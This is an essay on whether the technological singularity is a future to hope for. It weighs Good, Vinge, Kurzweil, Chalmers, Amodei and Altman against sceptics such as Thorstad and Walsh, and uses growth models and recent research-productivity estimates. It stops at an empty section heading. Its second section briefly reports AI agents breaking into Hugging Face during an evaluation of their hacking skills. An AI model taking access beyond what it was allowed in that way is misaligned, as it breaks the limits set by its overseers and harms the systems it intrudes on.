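# The case against the technological singularity as a future to hope for: suboptimality, fragility and catastrophic risk

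## What the singularity is and why people hope for it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which self-improving artificial intelligence makes technology advance faster than people can follow or control. Most accounts of it rest on an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and each round makes the next one faster or larger. The name comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, typically because its value goes to infinity. Many people who take the idea seriously look forward to it because they expect cures for most diseases, material abundance, far longer lives and, in time, a civilisation spread across many stars. Critics doubt that it will happen or that it would be desirable.

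The idea long belonged mostly to science fiction. Fortune (2026) reported in July that remarks by Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, had brought new attention to the term "singularity". Altman said he was thinking about what comes after superintelligence, his first "next thing" in more than a decade. That same month, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking skills. METR, which measures AI capabilities, described the incident in August.

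### Where the idea comes from

The mechanism goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many retellings drop that condition, but *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes the full sentence. Good thought it more probable than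 not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was less concerned with how the singularity would happen than with how it would affect prediction. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, whereas people can imagine "what if" and solve many problems thousands of times faster. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected superhuman minds to outpace people in the same way, making every existing model of the future useless. He reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". He said he would be surprised if the singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030, and he thought no law could stop it, because any country that held back would give others the advantage. This version of the idea is hard to reconcile with hope, because people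 who can't predict what follows the singularity can't know that it will be good, and Vinge himself named human extinction as one possibility.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, starts from trend lines. Kurzweil (2004), in *What's Your Law?*, describes evolution as a process with positive feedback: the methods that one stage produces go into making the next stage, so progress speeds up. Biology made people, people made technology, and people now use technology to make better technology. He had set the idea out at length in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). At the pace of 2001, Kurzweil calculated, the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress, and within a few decades machines would overtake human intelligence and cause "a rupture in the fabric of human history". His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* put human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers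 around 2045, according to Fortune. The merger is the hopeful part: people would "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold", in words that *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes. (That text, on a University of Southern California website, is not the better-known essay of the same name by Dario Amodei.)

The word "singularity" therefore covers several ideas. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers sorted them by strength. In the loosest sense, the word means only that technology changes ever faster, with unpredictable results. In the strictest sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity within a finite time, which is mathematically possible. Suppose that designers double the speed of computers with every two years of work, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now run twice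 as fast, so the next takes one year and the one after that six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Kurzweil's exponential curves, by contrast, give a finite value at every date, however steep they get. The infinite version is physically impossible, as Chalmers grants, though he thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits. He uses the word in a middle sense, for Good's chain of machines that build better machines, whether or not anything goes to infinity.

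His own argument for that chain has three premises, each of which holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of desire or deliberate prevention.

1. Within centuries there will be AI, by which Chalmers means a machine at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Within decades of that there will be AI+, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
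3. Within decades of AI+ there will be AI++, or superintelligence, which is at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse.

Chalmers gives two reasons for expecting AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it, that is, to simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some foresight, should be able to produce it faster. The step to AI+ also requires the method that produces AI to be extendible, meaning easy to improve. Some methods are not extendible. Biological reproduction produces human-level minds but offers no obvious way to make them more intelligent, and a more exact emulation of a brain is not a more intelligent brain. Learning algorithms can usually be improved, so Chalmers expects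 AI to lead to AI+.

The intelligence explosion is the step from AI+ to superintelligence, and it depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thinks this is perhaps the most promising point for opponents to challenge. Suppose a gain of 10 per cent in one generation leads to only 5 per cent in the next, and 2.5 per cent in the one after. The machines would keep improving forever, but their total gain over the machine that started the chain would approach only about 21 per cent. Only evidence about how much research improves with better researchers could rule this out.

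### Three claims under one name

People who discuss the singularity often treat three claims as one: that AI will improve itself, that the improvement will accelerate sharply, and that the result will be good for humanity. A person can accept any of them and doubt the others.

A weak form of self-improvement has already begun. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) describes researchers' use of today's AI tools to build better AI systems as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He concedes that it falls well short of a system rewriting its own code unaided. This weak form could continue for decades without a takeoff. A sharp acceleration also requires the proportionality thesis, or something close to it, to be true.

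The claim about benefit needs still more support, as Chalmers shows by distinguishing two capacities. G is any capacity that amplifies itself. Skill at programming might be one, since better programmers can write better programming systems. H is a capacity that people actually care about. An explosion in G brings an explosion in H only if the two are correlated. Chalmers finds this more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy, and he expects some measures of intelligence to correlate much better with calculating ability than with wisdom. He adds that G need not produce H directly, since a very capable designer might design systems that have H. Even so, each case needs an argument for the link, because more intelligence does not by definition bring more happiness.

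Writers differ along these lines. Vinge believed in self-improvement and acceleration and thought the outcome might be terrible. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes nearly the opposite view in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He describes enormous benefits but rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days, because hardware takes time to build and experiments take time to run. An argument against an intelligence explosion therefore weakens Vinge's forecast much more than Amodei's.

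### The case for hope

Amodei's essay makes the most carefully reasoned case for this hope, centred on medicine. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields, can work alone for weeks at a time, and runs in millions of copies, each at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He then lists what would hold it back: the slowness of the physical world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. For example, cells take time to grow, and clinical trials take years.

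Amodei still expects large gains because of how he thinks biology advances. Perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique such as gene editing or genome sequencing, drives more than half of the field's progress. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people more than once, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took them some 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Many also do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. Amodei infers that far more talent would yield such discoveries at least ten times as fast, and he suggests that powerful AI could compress a century of scientific and social progress into five to ten years. Most diseases would become curable and people would live longer. He hopes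 for similar gains in mental health, the growth of poor countries and government.

The tenfold figure is one former biologist's reading of his field's history. Hindsight makes it look stronger than it is, because a discovery only looks overdue after someone has made it and the equally promising ideas that led nowhere have been forgotten. But the argument has the strength of requiring only a large supply of very capable researchers, not an intelligence explosion. Someone who thinks Chalmers's chain would stop a little above human level could still accept most of it.

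Altman hopes for abundance. He writes that intelligence and energy have long been the two fundamental limits on human progress, and that both will become plentiful in the 2030s. This would happen partly because people would build the first million humanoid robots in the old way, and those robots would then mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that make more robots, chips and data centres. As that work is automated, the cost of intelligence should fall towards the cost of electricity. He says much less about where so much energy would come from. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he also expects the world to get rich so quickly that governments can consider policies they could never afford before. His singularity is "gentle" because he sees no wall like Vinge's. He describes exponential progress as looking vertical when people look ahead and flat when they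 look back, and he expects them to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes throughout.

Others hope for more than cures and wealth. Vinge counted immortality, or life for as long as the universe lasts, among the best outcomes people could ask for, though he doubted whether a mind that had to keep growing forever would feel much kinship with the person it began as. The largest hope concerns people who do not yet exist. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated how many there could be. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes the Milky Way, holds roughly 10¹³ stars. If about 10¹⁰ people could live around each, the region could support 10²³ people at a time, and each second of delay in settling it would mean that more than ten trillion potential lives are never lived. If minds could run on computers, the figure is far higher. Bostrom assumes that a star could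 power 10⁴² operations per second and that simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷, which gives about 10³⁸ lives lost for each century of delay, or 10²⁹ a second. His argument relies only on the rough size of these numbers.

Bostrom concludes from this that safety matters far more than speed, although the argument may seem to call for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas human choices might bring settlement forward or push it back by years or decades. A catastrophe that ended the whole enterprise would forfeit everything. He calculates that, for someone who wants as many good lives as possible, cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. (One per cent of a billion years is ten million.) He makes an exception for the view that morality concerns only people who are alive now or who will exist anyway. People alive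 now will die of old age if the technology comes too late, so anyone who holds this view has to weigh deaths from ageing against the chance of killing everyone. This is the best reason for haste in this literature, and it depends on the possibility that advanced technology will arrive in time to save some people now living. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the probability of that below 1 per cent.

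The better versions of this hope are conditional. Good's hope depended on the machine being docile. Amodei describes the world "if everything goes right". Altman first wants the alignment problem solved, so that AI systems pursue what people collectively want over the long term. He then wants access to be cheap and wide, so that no single person, company or country controls superintelligence. A critic can therefore agree that superintelligence could bring cures and abundance and still think these conditions are unlikely to be met.

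### The terms of the dispute

Much of the case against hoping for the singularity uses terms from engineering and operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics. A trip to the airport illustrates most of them.

Optimisation is the search for the option that scores best on a stated objective under stated conditions, as when a navigation app finds the quickest route through current traffic. Slack is capacity, stock, time or variety that is idle in normal conditions but available in a shock, such as the spare hour of a traveller who leaves early for the airport. Robustness is the ability to keep functioning under disturbance, including disturbance that nobody planned for. If a lorry overturns on the motorway, the early traveller still catches the plane. Fragility is a large loss of function from a small or unplanned disturbance. A traveller who has timed the drive to the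 minute can miss the flight, and lose the whole holiday, because of one slow junction.

"Suboptimality" and "suboptimisation" look almost alike but support different arguments. Suboptimality is falling short of the best score on a stated objective, whether by design or by nature. If the objective is to waste no time, leaving an hour early is suboptimal. Suboptimisation is optimising one part of a system at the expense of the whole. A family suboptimises if it books the cheapest flight, which leaves at six in the morning, and then pays more for a night taxi than it saved on the tickets.

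Suboptimality matters to the claim that imperfect systems last, because the performance they give up may be slack that protects them. A shortfall alone doesn't show that a system has such slack, since a traveller who oversleeps also falls short of the best plan but gains no protection. Suboptimisation matters to a separate worry, that a society could maximise machine intelligence and leave human life as a whole worse off.

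A global catastrophe does serious damage worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Bostrom's definition refers to intelligent life that originated on Earth rather than to humanity, so it might not cover a future in which machines replaced people and then flourished. The definition used here covers that future because it includes human extinction. An external hazard is one that could strike without any advanced AI, such as a supervolcanic eruption or a natural pandemic. Transition risk is the chance that developing superhuman AI itself causes an existential catastrophe.

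Critics of this hope make four arguments. The first is that runaway growth is unlikely, because each further advance may take more effort than the last one saves. The second is that highly optimised systems are fragile, and imperfect ones with slack may outlast them. The third is that a catastrophe could interrupt progress before a singularity arrives, or that trying to bring about a singularity could cause a catastrophe. The fourth is that even a singularity that hurt nobody might be undesirable, since it could take away things that people have reason to value, and some critics see the longing for it as a substitute for religion. Only the first argument disputes the mechanism that Good described, so the other three could be right even if his machine worked exactly as he expected.

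## Whether self-improving AI would lead to runaway growth

Researchers usually make the easy improvements first, so later ones tend to be harder. Self-improving AI would therefore lead to runaway growth only if each generation of machines improved on the last by enough to overcome the added difficulty.

### A model of growth

Let A be the level of AI technology, starting at 1, and suppose that it grows like this:

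dA/dt = g A^(1+e)

The left side is the speed at which A rises. On the right, g is the initial growth rate, and e describes how the growth rate responds to better technology. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of g A^e. When e is zero, the growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially. When e is above zero, the growth rate rises with A, and A goes to infinity at a finite time, 1/(e g). When e is below zero, A keeps rising without limit, but its growth rate falls.

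Suppose g is 0.693 a year, so that A doubles every year if e is zero. The level of A then depends on e as follows.

| e | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 10.6 | infinite at 2.9 years | – |
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 32 | 1,024 |
| −0.5 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 20 |
| −1 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.9 |

With e at 0.5, the first doubling takes about ten months and each later one takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 2.9 years. With e at −0.5, the first doubling takes about 14 months and each later one takes 41 per cent longer than the one before. In Chalmers's example of programs that keep doubling the speed of their own computers, e is 1. The rows of the table differ little after one year, so a short record of fast progress gives little information about e.

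Nothing physical reaches infinity, so e can't stay above zero forever. But a singularity would require e to be above zero, or very close to it, and to stay there while AI improves by several orders of magnitude. Sceptics need only doubt that it will stay there long enough.

### Reasons to expect growth to slow

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) makes the fullest sceptical case. Thorstad, a philosopher, grants that AI may come close to human intelligence and disputes only how fast its intelligence would grow from there. Many advocates of the hypothesis imagine machines hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold gain would take twenty years, so most of these advocates assume the faster growth that comes from an e above zero. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold within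 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad first argues that a claim like that needs very strong evidence, because fast growth often stops well short of the level its early trend would predict. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model of world population in which continued hyperbolic growth made the population infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected a population of about 11 billion for 2100.

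This is a good reason to start with a low probability, though it doesn't establish how low. It is a much weaker reason to doubt a burst of growth that lasts a year or two than to doubt growth that takes AI as far beyond people as people are beyond mice.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find, because each one found leaves fewer to find. Between the 1950s and the 2000s, the number of drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research fell from over forty to less than one. Computer chips are a closer parallel to AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years, continued because the industry kept putting more people and money into research. Thorstad doesn't think AI systems doing research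 would escape this, since the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them.

The chip figures are weaker evidence against the singularity than they seem, however. Over those 43 years chip capacity doubled about 21 times, while research effort had to double only about four times to keep the pace steady. If machines had done the research, and their numbers and skill had risen in step with chip capacity, research effort would have grown much faster than the problem got harder, and progress would have sped up. Nobody can turn transistors into researchers at that rate, but the example shows that e falls as ideas get harder to find and rises as the supply of artificial researchers grows. Evidence of falling research productivity measures only the first effect.

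Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, makes a stronger claim about diminishing returns. He observes that AI systems have tended to improve quickly at first and then get stuck, and notes that gains that halve with each generation might never take a system past twice its original intelligence. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that diminishing returns don't always lead to a ceiling. The terms of the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … keep shrinking, yet their sum grows without limit. But the sum grows slowly, taking more than 12,000 terms to pass 10, so this kind of improvement would not be explosive unless later rounds also took far less time than earlier ones. Yampolskiy has a better point when he adds that a system that keeps improving may also make more important discoveries, so returns need not diminish at all, though whether they do would have to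 be measured.

Bottlenecks could also limit growth, because a process can go no faster than its slowest necessary steps allow. Thorstad points out that if AI speeds up nine-tenths of the work without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole job gets only ten times faster. In chip-making, the steps AI might not be able to speed up include mining materials, building factories and generating power. Circuits also face physical limits. Transistors in the best ones are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, and pushing more energy through a circuit eventually overheats it. Walsh adds that computation itself has limits, since some problems have no general method of solution, and no amount of intelligence will produce one. Yampolskiy accepts that such limits exist but doubts that they matter here, because they may lie far beyond anything people would recognise as superintelligence,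 and many solvable problems remain. He seems right, since a distant limit would still allow a very large jump, and almost nobody seriously expects infinite growth.

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware it runs on. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, and few people would accept that they have. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022), who surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

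Walsh argues that faster hardware doesn't by itself bring more intelligence, because a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess, an example he adapted from Vinge. Yampolskiy answers that nobody has tried. He says a dog might learn to play decently with thousands of years of training, and that an old processor too slow to recognise live speech could do it if someone sped it up. He admits that the claim about the dog is speculation until somebody can simulate one. The example also matters less than it seems, because engineers use extra computing power to train different, larger programs, not just to run the same one faster.

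The apparently linear progress in AI is a more serious objection, but whether progress looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it. As Walsh himself notes, exponential growth on an ordinary scale is linear growth on a logarithmic one. Chess ratings are logarithmic, since each further 400 points multiplies the stronger player's expected odds by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. An intelligence explosion would depend on how much faster a better system can do AI research, which neither chess ratings nor transistor counts measure.

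Two of Walsh's other arguments concern this step from intelligence to better AI. The first is that there is no reason why human-level intelligence should be a tipping point, since it is one point on a spectrum that runs from cockroaches through mice to people. Yampolskiy replies that a human with unlimited time and paper could compute anything that a general-purpose computer can. This does little to answer Walsh, because an ordinary laptop with enough memory could too, and laptops don't improve themselves. The second argument is that people confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at doing tasks. Learning to recognise speech doesn't teach a program to write a better learning algorithm. Yampolskiy answers that a system better than people at everything would also be better at AI research, but he calls this probably the strongest of the six objections, since nobody knows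 how far intelligence can improve.

### Whether the arguments for an explosion survive

Thorstad examines two well-known arguments for runaway growth and finds both unconvincing. Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer. Chalmers argues that a relatively small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this example comes from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it can't show that high returns would last through many rounds of improvement. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and the machines he designed had little or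 no design ability of their own.

Bostrom gives a more detailed argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He sets the rate at which intelligence improves equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort spent improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further improvement takes. An explosion follows if effort is high while recalcitrance stays low. Bostrom suggests several reasons why it might stay low. For instance, the first computer emulation of a human brain would leave room for quick refinements, and an AI could absorb the contents of a great library or move to better hardware. Thorstad grants that all of this could happen. But refinements run out, as Bostrom concedes for emulations, and humanity already has the knowledge in the library. Bostrom's remaining suggestions, such as a single clever insight that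 completes a superintelligence, are possible, but he gives little evidence for them.

To get growth that reaches infinity, Bostrom also has to assume that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He bases this on a supposed history in which systems' capacity doubles every 18 months with constant effort, roughly in line with Moore's law and advances in software. But the effort that went into improving chips was not constant. This seems to be Thorstad's most damaging criticism of Bostrom, because it uses Bostrom's own evidence against him. However, it doesn't show that effort would stay scarce once machines supply it.

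Benthall (2015) shows in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that if recalcitrance stays constant while a system puts its growing intelligence into improving itself, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the system gains only a fixed amount each year, as in the bottom row of the table above. Benthall thinks recalcitrance would rise, and he uses prediction as his test case. A predictive system can compute more accurately only until its calculations are perfect, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It can't intelligently revise its starting assumptions without new data, which has to come from the outside world.

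Benthall gives a good argument against the idea that a mind could become superintelligent just by thinking, without new data or hardware. The argument is weaker when applied to an AI company, which buys data and chips all the time. He also does not show that present systems are near any of the limits he describes.

### What determines the feedback

Economists have begun to replace these general arguments with estimates. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. For the efficiency of AI software, this means that e is above zero. They make explicit that even fully automated research can fail to sustain the acceleration if new ideas become harder to find quickly enough, a possibility Good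 skipped when he wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design machines.

Whether self-improving AI would lead to runaway growth depends partly on the returns to research effort, or how much doubling that effort raises the efficiency of AI software. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson conclude that AI improving its own software could create feedback strong enough to outweigh diminishing returns, even with a fixed stock of chips. The first systems to fully automate AI development might then produce dramatically better ones within months. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that fixed computing power limits how many experiments researchers can run at once and that each new generation may take months to train, but they think there are plausible ways around both obstacles.

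The shortage of computing power for experiments is the harder of the two to dismiss. AI research relies largely on experiments, and by one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI put only about 10 per cent of its research computing into final training runs in 2024. If computing power and research labour are substitutes, a million artificial researchers can make up for scarce chips by choosing their experiments better. If they are complements, the extra researchers mostly wait for a turn to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline model, computing power and labour are substitutes. When they account for the ever larger models that frontier experiments need, the two are complements. The same data therefore support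 opposite answers about whether an explosion could run on software alone.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), gives computing power about two-thirds of the weight in research and labour the rest. If only labour grows, the effective return to research falls to about a third of its apparent value, below the level needed for an explosion. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought, Davidson responds to this kind of objection and quotes the research group Epoch AI, which knows of "no good estimate of this key parameter". Epoch instead relies on evidence from the rest of the economy, where inputs are often complements. That is a reasonable guess, but it's uncertain whether evidence from factories applies to research.

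The remaining influence on e is the set of tasks that AI can't do. Thorstad's example, in which AI can't do a tenth of the work, treats that share as fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lets it shrink. In its model, research consists of many tasks that complement one another. Each 1 per cent improvement in technology increases the AI research that a given amount of computing power supplies and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If people must do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can get at most ten times faster, however efficient AI becomes. If better AI cuts their share to a twentieth, the limit rises to twentyfold. Making existing AI more efficient is therefore no substitute for making it able to do more kinds of work. The model omits the shortage of computing power by design, so it covers only one of the ways in which an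 explosion could fail.

Bottlenecks can also produce a burst of growth that then dies down. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system whose overall efficiency depends on two parts, only one of which AI can improve. Progress is fast while that part causes most of the waste, and stalls once the other part does. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can only become twice as efficient. So a positive e in one year is weak evidence that e will be positive five years later.

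### Putting numbers on it

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate whether the feedback is now strong enough for an acceleration to sustain itself. They multiply three quantities, and a product above 1 means that it is.

- **The return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability, has roughly tripled each year. So has research effort. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.
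- **The response of ability to efficiency.** They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The estimate is 6.5, which means that a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
- **The response of research to ability.** This is how much research effort rises for each extra point on the index, and there is almost no direct evidence about it.

The product of 1, 6.5 and the unknown number has to exceed 1, so the unknown number has to exceed about 0.15. This means that one more point on the index would have to make research more than about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by that much.

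Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between then and Opus 4.8. Early studies found no clear benefit to engineers, and a well-known one found that AI slowed them down. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, well short of 15. The researchers think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, so on their central estimate AI progress is not yet self-sustaining.

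They call the calculation very rough. The 9 per cent is an average, so if the whole gain came in the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 19 per cent, above the threshold. The return to research is just as uncertain. The estimates they list for yearly progress in algorithms run from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for the entire process of building a model. In the same formula, the tenfold figure lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, so that 9 would be enough, and the 1.5-fold figure raises it to about 42. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Given these uncertainties, the gap between 9 and 15 means little. The more useful result is that the loop appears to be within range of the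 threshold and getting stronger.

The calculation leaves out the further feedback loops that revenue creates. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make better AI. These loops could push growth past the threshold even if research alone would not, but they are slower and require electricity, capital and local consent. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects.

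Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, estimates what would happen if the threshold were crossed. It simulates progress after AI has taken over AI research, again with computing power fixed. Davidson and Houlden think AI progress over a year could easily average more than three times its recent pace and might average more than ten times, but would not average thirty times without a major change of paradigm. They warn that their exact numbers should not be trusted. Still, even people who take an explosion seriously expect something like three to ten years of progress in one year, rather than Bostrom's thousandfold leap.

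Forecasters disagree about whether even that will happen soon. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth of effective computing power, which counts both hardware and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record at prediction, gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast is not directly comparable, since AI could build its successor without speeding up progress.

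### What AI now contributes to AI research

Walsh wrote in 2016 that deep learning algorithms had not improved themselves and that every improvement had come from people thinking hard, but this is no longer a good description. Cunningham and colleagues report that models now generally beat people who are given between 8 and 40 hours to optimise code, though the models still often fail at complex debugging. Anthropic also compared its models' choices about what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers. The models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. Skill at tasks therefore carries over to skill at improving AI to some extent, though unevenly, which weakens Walsh's argument that it doesn't.

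Anthropic's own figures suggest that AI's role in its research has grown quickly. In a September 2026 post, the company said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Its engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But lines of code are a poor measure of discovery, and AI's share of the work doesn't show how fast research is progressing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that greater AI participation doesn't by itself demonstrate a sustained process of improvement, in which the gains from one round add to the capacity for the next. A laboratory could give a quarter of its work to AI and progress no faster, if its speed depended on the remaining three-quarters.

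METR's time horizons come closer to measuring pace. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. These results answer Thorstad's challenge to advocates to produce a plausible measure on which performance, and not just hardware, grew exponentially. They don't show that AI is driving its own improvement, because laboratories were also adding staff and computing power. By May 2026 METR was calling any measurement above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks were too short for the best models, whose results would be the most useful for telling exponential growth from something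 faster.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, benchmarks may be measuring progress on the parts of research that are easy to check, while the hard parts remain difficult for AI.

An experiment by METR supports that suspicion. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) let AI agents spend money on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. For human contributors, each 1 per cent of extra speed cost about $2,500 of labour. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. This is thin evidence, because the agents' curve comes from a single run, but it fits the pattern that Walsh and Thorstad predict, in which easy improvements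 come quickly and further ones are hard to find. An intelligence explosion would require AI to keep making improvements of this kind.

The evidence of 2026 has therefore damaged some sceptical claims much more than others. It is no longer credible that AI can't contribute to its own improvement, or that its abilities on demanding tasks rise only in a straight line. The objection from diminishing returns remains plausible, and a shortage of computing power for experiments may still hold research back. Thorstad's demand for strong evidence of growth sustained through many orders of magnitude is also still unmet. But his advice to give the hypothesis little credence is harder to apply to the near term, because the feedback loop might be at half the required strength or already past it, and that range doesn't justify confidence in either direction.

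### No singularity does not mean no transformative AI

Even if the sceptics are entirely right about growth, enormous change is still possible. Walsh predicted in 2016 that machines would reach superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years. He doubted only that their improvement would then run away, and thought that people might have to program much of it "painfully ourselves". In the growth model, when e is −0.5, each doubling takes longer than the last, but the technology still becomes 20 times better in ten years. When e is zero, there is still no singularity in the strict sense, but the technology becomes more than a thousand times better over the same period.

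Rapid self-improvement in AI may not change ordinary life much. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Self-improvement requires only the narrow ones, so AI could improve quickly in software, mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the answer, but slowly in medicine or public administration. Most people would be disappointed by an intelligence explosion of this kind.

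Amodei's hope for faster medicine could still be fulfilled if e is below zero, but hopes that depend on when a technology arrives are much more vulnerable to delay. Thorstad gives the example of people who pay to have their bodies or brains frozen, expecting that future technology will revive or upload them. The longer they wait, the more likely the preservation is to fail or the company storing them is to go out of business.

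## Whether imperfect systems are more robust

Even if self-improving AI did lead to runaway growth, a civilisation that depended on it might not last. Forests and old cities look wasteful by an engineer's standards, yet many of them have survived fires, plagues and wars. Some critics of optimisation think the waste is part of the reason. Applied to the singularity, their thought becomes an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

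1. Systems that last keep slack, variety and redundancy, meaning spare parts or pathways that can do the same job.
2. Optimisation removes these things.
3. A singularity is a path of ever stronger optimisation.
4. Serious shocks will come.
5. So the path to a singularity will fail or end badly.

The conclusion follows only if nothing can last without slack, variety and redundancy. Otherwise, a singularity could be one of the exceptions. These features also have to suit the shock, since a spare hour helps a traveller stuck in traffic but not one whose flight is cancelled. And slack has to cause survival, because if it is merely common in old systems, removing it might do no harm. Most of the evidence comes from biology, because living things have a far longer record of survival than anything people have built.

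### The case from biology

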